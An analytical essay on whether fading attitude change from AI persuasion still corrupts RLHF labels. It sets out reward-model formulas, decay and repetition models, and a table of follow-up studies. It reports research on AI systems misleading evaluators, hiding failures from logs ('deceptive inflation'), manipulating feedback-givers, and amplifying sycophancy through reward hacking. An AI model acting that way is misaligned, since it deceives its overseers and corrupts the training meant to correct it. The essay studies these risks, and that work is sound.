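# Short-lived attitude change and the corruption of human feedback in AI training

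## How human feedback trains a model, and why fading persuasion is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare or rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs the second scores highly. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

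Language models can also persuade people, but researchers mostly find that the change in people's attitudes shrinks over the following weeks or months. This is reassuring to the extent that people who drift back to their own views should still be able to notice what a model gets wrong and train it out. The opposing argument is that a temporary change can corrupt the feedback if it lasts while people are judging outputs, because their recorded verdicts stay the same when they later change their minds. Which side is right depends a good deal on what happens to a verdict after someone gives it.

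### From one choice to a new model

In an experiment on labeling AI answers, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) had people choose between two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star." One answer explains that the planet Venus shines like a star in the morning, that people linked it with the Devil, and that the name may have passed to Lucifer that way. The other states flatly that Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. One participant chose the Venus answer. That person is an *evaluator*, someone whose judgment of an output helps train or check a model, and the recorded choice is a *label*.

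Each label carries little information. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some interfaces let evaluators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers usually reduce the mark to a binary signal. The signal means only that the evaluator judged one answer better than the other, and both may be wrong. Datasets often include a timestamp but seldom include anything about what the evaluator had been reading beforehand. This is one reason Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a label as a "situated record of comparative judgment" and not a direct measurement of quality.

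Next comes the *reward model*, which learns from a large pile of labels to predict human judgments. It gives every answer a score r, and the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) is that the probability of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores to minimize the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the comparisons. If the Venus answer and the planet answer start with equal scores, the predicted preference is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If the Venus answer scores one point higher, the prediction rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. The expression has no term for truth, so whether an answer is true affects the scores only through the evaluators' choices.

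For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. Nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels contained considerable disagreement even before accounting for persuasion.

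Next, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. This makes the model more likely to write in whatever manner the reward model associates with winning, rather than simply memorizing the Venus answer. That manner could be mentioning evidence, opening with a hedge, or just writing at a certain length, depending on thousands of other labels.

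The cycle, called a *training round*, can then start again. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best model, fitting a new reward model to them and updating once more. Developers want fresh labels because a reward model works best on outputs like those it learned from. Lambert describes a typical purchase of labels as weekly batches over about six weeks, with the hope that the model is visibly improving by the fourth or fifth. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates repeated rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human evaluators. This makes the experiments affordable, but it also means they include no evaluators who could be persuaded.

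Current training relies only partly on human judgment. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and AI models supply some of the preference labels. Lambert notes that the exact mix of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. The dispute about persuasion concerns the part of training that still depends on human judgment.

### What it means for persuasion to fade

An attitude is a person's favorable or unfavorable view of a topic, such as a tax or a vaccine. Experimenters usually measure *attitude change* by comparing the numerical ratings of people who received a persuasive message with those of similar people who did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

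*Retention* is the share of the immediate effect that remains after a stated time:

retention at time t = (effect at time t) / (effect immediately afterwards).

The *half-life* is the time it takes for the effect to fall to half its size. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, retention after t days is 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life in days. For example, if a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale and 4 of those points remain after 30 days, retention is 40% and the half-life is about 23 days. The formula would then predict that roughly 1.6 points remain after another 30 days. Real effects may not follow this formula. If part of an effect vanishes overnight and the rest persists, extrapolating from a half-life calculated from two measurements will give misleading predictions.

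When someone chooses between two answers, the relevant quantity is the *labeling-time effect*, which is how far an output moves the evaluator's judgment at that moment, beyond what the output's quality warrants. Neither of the numbers above measures this effect.

### The reassuring argument

Written out as premises, the argument that fading persuasion protects human correction goes like this:

1. The measured effects of AI persuasion are modest.
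2. Most of the effect fades within weeks or months.
3. Evaluators therefore return to their own views.
4. Judging from those views, they give later feedback that corrects the errors in their earlier feedback.

Simon and Altay (2025) defend the first two premises in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay on AI and elections. They argue that people adjust their beliefs toward new information, but only slightly, and that the adjustment rarely leads to a lasting change in attitude or behavior. They draw on a long record of disappointing campaign results, including a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election choices to be zero.

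Some of the reasons behind that record don't apply to evaluators, though. Campaign messages compete for attention, and many voters never take them in, whereas evaluators are paid to read the output. In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots have shifted people's views on conspiracy theories and vaccination, but cautions that participants in a major study were paid to talk to the models, so the effects might be weaker in ordinary life. That caution is sensible for elections, but it doesn't apply to labeling, where people are normally paid for their attention.

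Whether a model's persuasive effect is modest also depends on how its developer trained it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training (the stage that includes RLHF) could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51% when they aimed it at persuasion, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Ordinary RLHF does not explicitly aim at persuasion, but evaluators are supposed to catch a drop in accuracy that accompanies a gain in persuasiveness.

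Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) support the conclusion, rather than the premises, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay with broader concerns. They expect control over AI to stay mainly with people and organizations, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, some of the essay's predictions, including those on persuasion. This disagreement may not matter much for labeling, because a model that only equalled a trained human persuader could presumably still sway a labeler's choice between two closely matched answers.

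Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic still. In their essay "AI is easy to control" they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, a figure that *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* reports and disputes. They think it will be easy to instill human values in AI, even in systems that think too fast for people to supervise directly. Another response, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that RLHF trains a system to produce outputs that make graders click approval, and that graders would not necessarily prefer a system that is good at this.

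None of these authors makes the full four-step argument. Simon and Altay were explaining why AI did not swing elections, and Pope and Belrose do not rest their case on persuasion wearing off. The argument is reconstructed from findings that others report for other purposes, so it would be unfair to attribute it to any of them. It is still worth examining because it is easy to go from "the effect fades" to "so people can correct it" without noticing the step.

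### Two replies that need separate evidence

The reply to this argument contains two claims that are easily confused. The *fixed-label claim* is that an evaluator labels an output while still under its influence, and that the label does not change afterwards. The *renewal claim* is that *re-exposure*, meaning exposure to more persuasive outputs before the effect of earlier ones has gone, offsets the decay.

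The fixed-label claim concerns labels on the persuasive outputs themselves, and it does not require the persuasion to last. It requires only that the effect be above zero and lean in a consistent direction when the label is given. If a rater approves an answer and sees through it five minutes later, the recorded label is the same as if the effect had lasted five years. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how training to maximize human feedback creates an incentive to use manipulative tactics wherever they win approval.

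The consistent direction matters because random mistakes tend to cancel over many labels, while shared ones do not. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, one label in five comes from evaluators whose distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for that kind rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly widens the score gap in its favor by about 0.12. In the ideal solution to the training problem, the odds of the model giving the favored answer are then multiplied by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. The example concerns distress rather than persuasion, but the calculation is the same whatever causes the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar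 reasoning to flattery. If evaluators favor answers that affirm a user's stance, the learned reward favors agreement, and optimization can then amplify that bias.

The fourth premise, that later feedback would undo this, does not follow simply from the evaluators' recovery. In the next training round, they see new outputs from a model that has moved toward the style that won last time. If that style persuades people on sight, it can persuade them again. A *delayed judgment* might help, which someone makes after an interval, from outcomes or independent evidence, without rereading the persuasive output. Developers can also discard bad labels, but only after somebody notices that they are bad. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

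The renewal claim concerns judgments made away from the persuasive outputs, such as an audit of old labels or a decision about the instructions for the next round. The optimist is right that fading helps with these judgments, because people whose views have recovered can look back at a batch of labels and see that something went wrong. But according to the renewal claim, they may never get the time to recover, since they keep reading the model's outputs. A six-week labeling contract is short compared with effects that take weeks or months to fade.

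However, a delivery schedule does not show how often any one person reads the outputs, because vendors may rotate their evaluators and the auditors may be people who never labeled anything. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that evaluators' preferences drift further the longer they are exposed to distressing material, but concede that outsiders cannot test this without the companies' records of individual evaluators. Testing the renewal claim likewise requires figures for how often people encounter persuasive outputs and how much of each effect remains between encounters. The fixed-label claim needs neither figure. Even if the labels are biased, the auditors' judgment may still be sound, in which case correction can still work if someone carries out the audit.

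### An attitude is not a verdict on an answer

The durability research mostly measures attitudes to topics, while most labels depend on a narrower belief that one answer is correct, or at least better than another. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, marked whether an output made up facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They approved more of the model's wrong outputs after RLHF than before it, a kind of mistake people can make without any change in their attitudes.

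Beliefs can also change without attitudes changing. Simon and Altay point to research showing that fact-checking reliably reduces misperceptions but has a negligible influence on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. So whether a change in belief lasts is poor evidence of whether a change in attitude lasts, and vice versa.

A further difficulty for the third premise is that people can return to their own view only if they had one. Voters often have a party loyalty that goes back to early life, and they return to it as a persuasive message wears off. Few evaluators have an existing opinion about Lucifer and the planets. Wu shows how weakly people can hold such judgments. After participants chose between two answers, the experiment sometimes showed them the rejected answer, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Across 50 people, 91% of 200 such swaps went undetected.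 The person who had picked the Venus answer praised the planet answer as specific and accurate. The experiment does not measure persuasion, because Wu misled people about what they had chosen, and no output won them over. It does suggest that evaluators may have no settled view of unfamiliar material to return to.

The distinction between attitudes and beliefs isn't perfectly clean. Some prompts ask about politics, and an evaluator's attitude to the topic can decide the label. Auditors may also rely on a general trust in the model, which looks more like an attitude than a belief about any one answer. A half-life measured on opinions about immigration might therefore be a rough first guess at how long an auditor stays well disposed toward a model, but it is almost no guide to whether the next evaluator will accept that Lucifer is a planet.

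## Theory: what decay and repetition do to recorded labels

Suppose a persuasive answer moves an evaluator's judgment by an amount b0 at the moment of reading. If the evaluator waits t days and then judges the answer without rereading it, the remaining effect is

b(t) = b0 · r(t),

where r(t) is retention, which starts at 1 and falls as the persuasion fades. The half-life matters only through r(t). Someone who labels the answer straight after reading it does so at t = 0, so the label carries the whole of b0 whether the half-life is a day or a year. An exception would be an effect so brief that it faded during the few minutes of the comparison itself.

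The label then stays fixed while the evaluator's view drifts back. After t days the two differ by b0 · (1 − r(t)), which grows as the persuasion fades. If an answer moved someone by 10 points and 4 of them remain a month later, the label is 6 points away from what that person would now say. If the persuasion never faded, they would still agree with their label. Fast fading is therefore good for the evaluator, but it doesn't correct the dataset unless someone asks the evaluator again.

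### How a worse answer wins

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their scores. Adding the labeling-time effect gives

P(A over B) = σ(Δq + δ),

where Δq is the quality gap (A's quality minus B's) and δ is the extra push that A gets from being more persuasive than B. Both are in the units of the reward model's scores. A δ of 0.5 would turn an even contest into one that A wins 62% of the time. Only the difference in persuasiveness counts, so δ is zero when two answers are equally persuasive, however persuasive that is.

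Suppose A is worse than B by 0.3 but has a δ of 0.5. Without the persuasion, evaluators would choose A about 43% of the time. With it, A appears better by 0.2, and they choose it about 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score A above B by 0.2, and the error can't be detected from the labels.

Now let the same people judge later without rereading, when retention is 0.4. The persuasive push has fallen to 0.2, the total is −0.1, and A wins 47.5% of the time. They prefer B again, though by less than they should. For the preference to come out right, retention has to be below 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Under exponential decay that takes about three-quarters of a half-life, which is 3 days if the half-life is four days and 17 days if it is 23. Closely matched answers take longer. With a quality gap of only 0.1, retention has to fall below 0.2, and that takes 2.3 half-lives.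 (Those mistakes also cost the least, since the two answers are nearly as good as each other.)

This calculation overstates the benefit of delay because it assumes that the persuasion fades but the evaluator's grasp of the quality gap does not, and people forget good reasons too. If both terms shrink to 40% of their original size, the total is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the evaluator still picks A 52% of the time. Waiting reverses the verdict only if the persuasion fades faster than the evaluator's knowledge of the answer's flaws, or if new evidence appears, such as a program crashing.

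### Why more labels don't remove the bias

Collecting more labels, the usual remedy for unreliable judgments, works well against random error but can make an error caused by persuasion more likely to win the majority. Without persuasion, a panel of 100 independent evaluators in the example would give A, the wrong answer, a majority only about 5% of the time, and a larger panel would do so even less often. With persuasion, 100 evaluators give A a majority about 82% of the time, and 1,000 evaluators do so 99.9% of the time.

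People differ in how easily an answer sways them, and some may even react against a persuasive style. If these opposing effects balance, they behave roughly like random error, and collecting more labels averages them out. However, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that evaluators who work under the same conditions may make similar errors, which would reduce the information in their labels. In their example, 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, and their labels carry only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the size of the shift in it. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF evaluators, so the figure of 48 only illustrates what is possible.

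*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes the same point more strongly, since its theorems assume unlimited comparison data and the bias remains. It also shows that the bias toward flattery comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because only these can change the overall reward for agreement. The equivalent for persuasion would be comparisons between a persuasive answer and a plain one. Once a model writes everything in the persuasive style, evaluators rarely see such pairs, so their comparisons no longer add to the bias or provide evidence against it.

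In that theory, whether the reward favors agreement depends on the average log-odds across pairs, not on how many pairs agreement wins. If persuasive answers win nine kinds of comparison by 55% to 45% (+0.2 each in log-odds) and lose the tenth by 88% to 12% (−2), the average is slightly negative. A persuasive style that usually helps a little but occasionally fails badly could therefore get a lower reward than plain writing, which supports the optimists.

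### What optimization does with a small error

A reward model can be right about most outputs and still be a poor training target, because training pushes the model toward the outputs with the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. The starting model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the rare answer is the worst. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score, and the rare answer gets the highest reward.

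The same set-up can show what happens as the penalty for departing from the starting model weakens. Let the spurious score be 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two, as if only the rare one were persuasive. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. With a fairly strong penalty (λ = 0.1), the ideal solution gives the best answer 78% of the time and the worst 9%, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.02), it gives the worst answer 86% of the time, and average acceptability drops to 0.47. A developer who checked quality only after training with the stronger penalty would have no reason to worry about the reward model.

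Averaging several reward models is one defense against this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines which part of the error remains after averaging and how a limited search over outputs can exploit it. If every reward model learns from the same persuaded evaluators, averaging leaves δ in the error, because nothing in their training would make the models differ on it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, measures how often real reward models have a tilt that optimization could exploit. The researchers used factual questions in which the user put forward a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that went along with the user scored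 higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement with the error became more common on the prompts with that tilt and less common on the others.

So optimization improved results on most prompts and worsened them on a large minority. This fits the formula, where training can push toward the truth or away from it depending on the sign of Δq + δ. But the evidence is about agreement with users rather than persuasion of evaluators, and the tilt may be partly due to the reward models' failure to identify good corrections.

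### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

None of this explains where δ comes from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives an error of this kind from missing information. In one of its examples, an AI agent installs graphics software, and the evaluator sees only a log of the work. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped that step or tried it, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will prefer that log to one that shows an error, and training then teaches the agent to hide its failures.

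Formally, an evaluator who sees an observation forms a belief about what actually happened, then chooses between two cases by comparing their expected value under that belief. Call the true value of a case G and its apparent value G_obs. The choice probability is

P(A over B) = σ(β(G_obs(A) − G_obs(B))),

where β sets how closely choices follow the difference. Taking β as 1, this is the earlier formula, with δ equal to the amount by which the evaluator overrates A minus the amount by which they overrate B.

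With unlimited comparisons, RLHF ranks highest the behavior with the highest average G_obs, which is the one that looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behavior is not actually the best, its average G_obs − G must be higher than the best behavior's, because it looks better but is worse. Evaluators must therefore be overrating the agent's work more, underrating it less, or both. They call it "deceptive inflation" when the agent increases overrating to look better, and "overjustification" when it reduces underrating in a way that makes its work worse.

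Scott Emmons, a coauthor, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using stories about cleaning the house as a child. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room while his parents were trying to watch television, so that they could see him working, is overjustification. Emmons stressed that the definition makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. An agent can learn to hide the dirt by trial and error, without any model of what the parents believe.

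Making the evaluator more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In simulations of the installation example, the agent stopped hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion reached exactly the threshold that the theory predicted. But in a second example, where successful installations leave no message by default, an evaluator who distrusts silence leads the agent to produce long, unwanted logs.

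The authors assume in passing that the evaluator is "stateless," meaning that each judgment depends only on the observations in front of the person, not on earlier ones. This is their most useful assumption for the dispute about fading, because it means that people in effect recover completely between one label and the next, and the feedback still goes wrong. That result supports the fixed-label claim about as directly as theory can. It doesn't bear on the renewal claim, because an evaluator with no memory keeps no earlier effect that repetition could renew.

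The proof also assumes unlimited data, a single evaluator with fixed values, and observations fully determined by events. It describes the result of the best possible training, and real training often stops well short of that. The examples involve hidden events, whereas persuasion usually works on people who can read every word. This difference may not matter much, because the theory allows any belief, rational or not, so it could cover an answer that misleads through its wording.

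Lang and colleagues also consider the case where developers know how evaluators form their beliefs and can correct for the errors, which amounts to knowing δ and subtracting it. This correction produced the truly best behavior in three of four small tests, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. But the method requires knowing what each evaluator would believe on seeing each output. Comparing immediate labels with later ones might give an estimate, though only for persuasion that fades.

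### What repetition adds

An evaluator with a memory brings something of the earlier outputs to each new one. Suppose that each output adds b0 to the effect, that the effect decays exponentially at a rate k per day, and that the person reads a new output every T days. The half-life is then ln 2 / k. Just after an exposure, the total is b0 plus whatever is left of the total from last time:

new peak = b0 + (old peak) · e^(−kT).

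Over many exposures this adds up to b0 · (1 + e^(−kT) + e^(−2kT) + …), which settles at

peak = b0 / (1 − e^(−kT)).

The trough, just before the next exposure, is the peak multiplied by e^(−kT):

trough = b0 · e^(−kT) / (1 − e^(−kT)).

If exposures come exactly one half-life apart, the peak is twice b0 and the trough equals b0.

If b0 is 10 points on a 100-point scale and the half-life is four days (an estimate from research on repeated exposure), weekly exposure gives a peak of about 14 points and a trough of about 4. Successive peaks are 10, 13.0, 13.9 and 14.1, so a labeling contract of six weekly batches would be long enough for the peaks to level off. With monthly exposure the peak is about 10 and the trough about 0.1, so each output has almost the same effect as the first. Daily exposure gives a peak of about 63 points, which would carry someone who began at the middle of the scale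 well past its end. Simple addition must therefore fail when exposures are frequent, though it may be a fair approximation when they are rare.

At the other extreme, each exposure might only restore the effect to b0, so the effect doesn't accumulate. The peak is then always 10 points, and the trough is 10 · e^(−kT).

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, offer something in between, in work on recommendation systems. In their model of familiarity, each exposure moves a person's preferences a fixed fraction γ of the remaining distance toward the content, so later exposures move people less than earlier ones. They model the drift back to a baseline separately. Putting the two ideas together, with a ceiling M and a first exposure worth b0 = γM, gives

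peak = b0 / (1 − (1 − γ) · e^(−kT)).

When γ is 1, the effect only returns to b0 each time. As γ approaches zero with b0 fixed, the formula becomes simple addition. The table uses an arbitrary ceiling of 40 points to show the pattern, so γ is 0.25.

| Days between exposures | Simple addition: peak / trough | Ceiling of 40 points: peak / trough | Return to b0: peak / trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 / 53 | 27 / 23 | 10 / 8 |
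| 7 | 14 / 4 | 13 / 4 | 10 / 3 |
| 30 | 10 / 0.1 | 10 / 0.1 | 10 / 0.1 |

The three versions barely differ when exposures are a month apart but differ widely when they are a day apart, so an experiment has to use closely spaced exposures to tell them apart. In all three, a person who has just read a persuasive output is at b0 or above. The differences in how the versions treat accumulation matter more for people who judge between exposures, such as an auditor who reviews old labels before reading anything new that day.

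This leftover effect may not bias a comparison. If a month of reading has left an evaluator with a general trust in the model, and both answers come from that model, the trust raises both scores equally and cancels out. It does not cancel out when someone rates a single answer or decides whether the model is ready for release. A leftover preference for one style, such as confident answers, would add to δ whenever one answer is more confident than the other. A measured half-life is therefore not enough to determine whether repetition corrupts labels, because that also depends on which attitude remains.

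These formulas all assume that b0 stays the same from one exposure to the next. But people might learn to recognize a persuasive trick, in which case b0 shrinks with practice and renewal weakens by itself.

### When renewed influence is the best strategy

In these formulas, somebody sets the schedule of exposure. But a model in training may also affect what its evaluators see and how they feel about it. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of RLHF to people with hidden internal states, such as amusement or frustration, which change during an interaction and affect the feedback. The state can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it could include a persuasive effect that fades, although the paper does not specify a rate of decay.

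However, their measure of success is the person's total satisfaction, which depends on the internal state. If that state includes being under the influence of a persuasive answer, the extra satisfaction counts as genuine. An algorithm guaranteed to learn efficiently in this framework may therefore still raise satisfaction through persuasion.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose satisfaction should count when an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function, the rule that scores what happens by how much the person values it. In one example, the system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob hates this and scores it at −100. Once influenced, he scores further exposure at +100. If the system does nothing for one step, he returns to his natural state.

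Bob's persuasion fades as fast as possible, since a single quiet step removes all of it. Yet if the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them, its best strategy over any period longer than two steps is to expose him every time. The first exposure lowers the sum by 100, the second makes up for that loss, and each later one is a net gain. The system therefore still has an incentive to influence Bob even though the effect fades, but it has to keep exposing him.

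This is an example, not a general law. The paper also proves a general theorem, but for the opposite case, in which a person who has changed can never change back. In that case, influence becomes the best strategy over a long enough period if the average score available afterwards is sufficiently higher than the best available without it. The theorem doesn't cover the gradual fading that experiments measure, which lies between the example's one-step recovery and the theorem's permanent change. The framework also assumes that the designer knows how people's values change, which nobody does in practice.

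Shortening the planning period is not a reliable fix. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to an objective in which the person scores everything afterwards, in whatever state they are in by then. Under that objective, a system can benefit from influencing the person even over a single step, because someone who would have objected beforehand no longer does when they score. This corresponds to labeling at t = 0. They also describe a case where short planning causes the problem. Clickbait gets immediate approval but gradually erodes users' trust in a recommendation system, so a system that looked further ahead would avoid it. An evaluator who slowly learned to distrust a persuasive style would similarly discourage its use, but a label on a single answer usually comes too early to reflect that distrust.

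The paper also raises a difficulty for the idea of a labeling-time effect, because the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable, such as a teacher or therapist changing what somebody wants. Calling part of an evaluator's response unwarranted requires a standard of quality that does not come from that response. Such a standard exists for whether a program runs, but when the answer is about how to live, it is much less clear that the person was right before the conversation and wrong after it.

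Carroll and colleagues also warn that retraining the reward model periodically may not be enough, since someone whose preferences have shifted may express the shifted preferences again. Fading could help here, provided that the people who give the new feedback have had a break and can judge without reading more persuasive outputs, old or new. With the four-day half-life and the 40-point ceiling, someone who has read persuasive outputs every day starts at 27 points and needs about 19 days away from them for the effect to fall to 1 point. That is less than a week longer than the roughly 13 days needed after a single output.

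## Experiments on how long AI persuasion lasts

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people for their views just before and just after a conversation and never contact them again, so they can't show how long any change lasts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all the studies it covered worked this way. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is typical in that it measured how far manipulative conversations shifted people's beliefs, but not how long the shifts lasted.

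Several teams have tested whether AI's effects on political attitudes last. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people in the UK a month after GPT-4o had argued with them about a political issue. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, then surveyed participants again more than a month later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues had Democrats talk for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, then checked a week later whether they still felt warmer toward Republicans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longest, re-contacting participants five to ten months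 after an experiment that compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers.

Other experiments covered morality, vaccination and conspiracy theories. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss cases of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative, with a chatbot that tried to make them stricter or more lenient. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used moral dilemmas and a model that argued either from fixed rules or from overall well-being. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested three-minute chats that encouraged parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. *Reducing belief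 in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tried to talk people out of theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

In the table, d is the gap between groups, measured in standard deviations. Where the researchers gave no percentage, the last column shows the later effect divided by the immediate one.

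| Study | What people rated | Immediate effect | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward Republicans | 9.75 points of 100 | 1 week | 11% (averages) or 21% (ranks) |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality of an act, when the chatbot argued for leniency | 0.5 points on a 9-point scale | 14–16 days | About 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | d = 0.90 (rules), 0.98 (well-being) | 2 weeks | 59%, 74% |
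| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK political issues | About 10 points of 100 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | 2–3 points of 100 | Over a month | 34%, or 25–26% by stricter methods |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | About 7 points of 100 | 1–2 months | Unknown (the follow-ups covered other beliefs) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Intention to vaccinate | d = 0.33–0.48 | 45 days | None detectable |
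| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Charity donation | 21 pence of £1 | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK political issues | 12.9 points of 100 | 5–10 months | 14% |

### Political attitudes after a month

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had a persuasive conversation, usually about nine minutes long, with people who did not. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so the conversation's effect was about 10 points and the message's about 7. A month later, 36% of the conversation's effect remained for the first chat and 42% for the second.

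The similar figure of "about a third" from Lin and colleagues measures something slightly different. They used each person's immediate change to predict that person's change at follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean that people kept the whole change, and a coefficient of 0 would mean that the immediate change did not predict the later one. For candidate preference the coefficient was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.44, so someone who had moved 10 points toward Harris would on average still be 3.4 points closer to her at follow-up.

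They used this method for its statistical power. When an effect of 2 or 3 points shrinks by two-thirds, an ordinary comparison between groups will often miss what is left. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of effect size, sample size and decay. The ordinary comparison found a significant effect at follow-up in 163 of them, and their method found one in 339. But the method's coefficient includes changes of mind that the chatbot did not cause. Costello and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the election study, use the same method and call its results only suggestive for this reason.

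The ordinary comparison in the election study puts the remaining effect on candidate preference at 26% of the original, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The coefficient also drops to 0.25 if the 16% of participants who did not return for the follow-up are assumed to have lost the whole effect. A fair summary is that between a quarter and a third of the effect remained.

The results for stated votes show how unreliable a single persistence percentage can be. People who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked with the pro-Trump one, and the difference was 2.97 points a month later. The corresponding effect of the pro-Trump chatbot on Trump votes fell from 2.22 points to 0.04. About 97% of the first effect therefore remained, compared with about 2% of the second, but both percentages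 are probably noisy because each comes from dividing one small estimate by another. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments in Canada and Poland, where the immediate effects on stated votes were larger (about 6 to 10 points), but their supplement gives follow-up results only for the United States.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election study, presents the third of the attitude shift that remained after a month as an answer to critics who assume that such shifts are volatile and inconsequential. Someone optimistic about human correction could instead point to the two-thirds that disappeared.

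### Up to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone an AI model or a human had tried to persuade in their recent experiments. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 rated the same issues again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, though its confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

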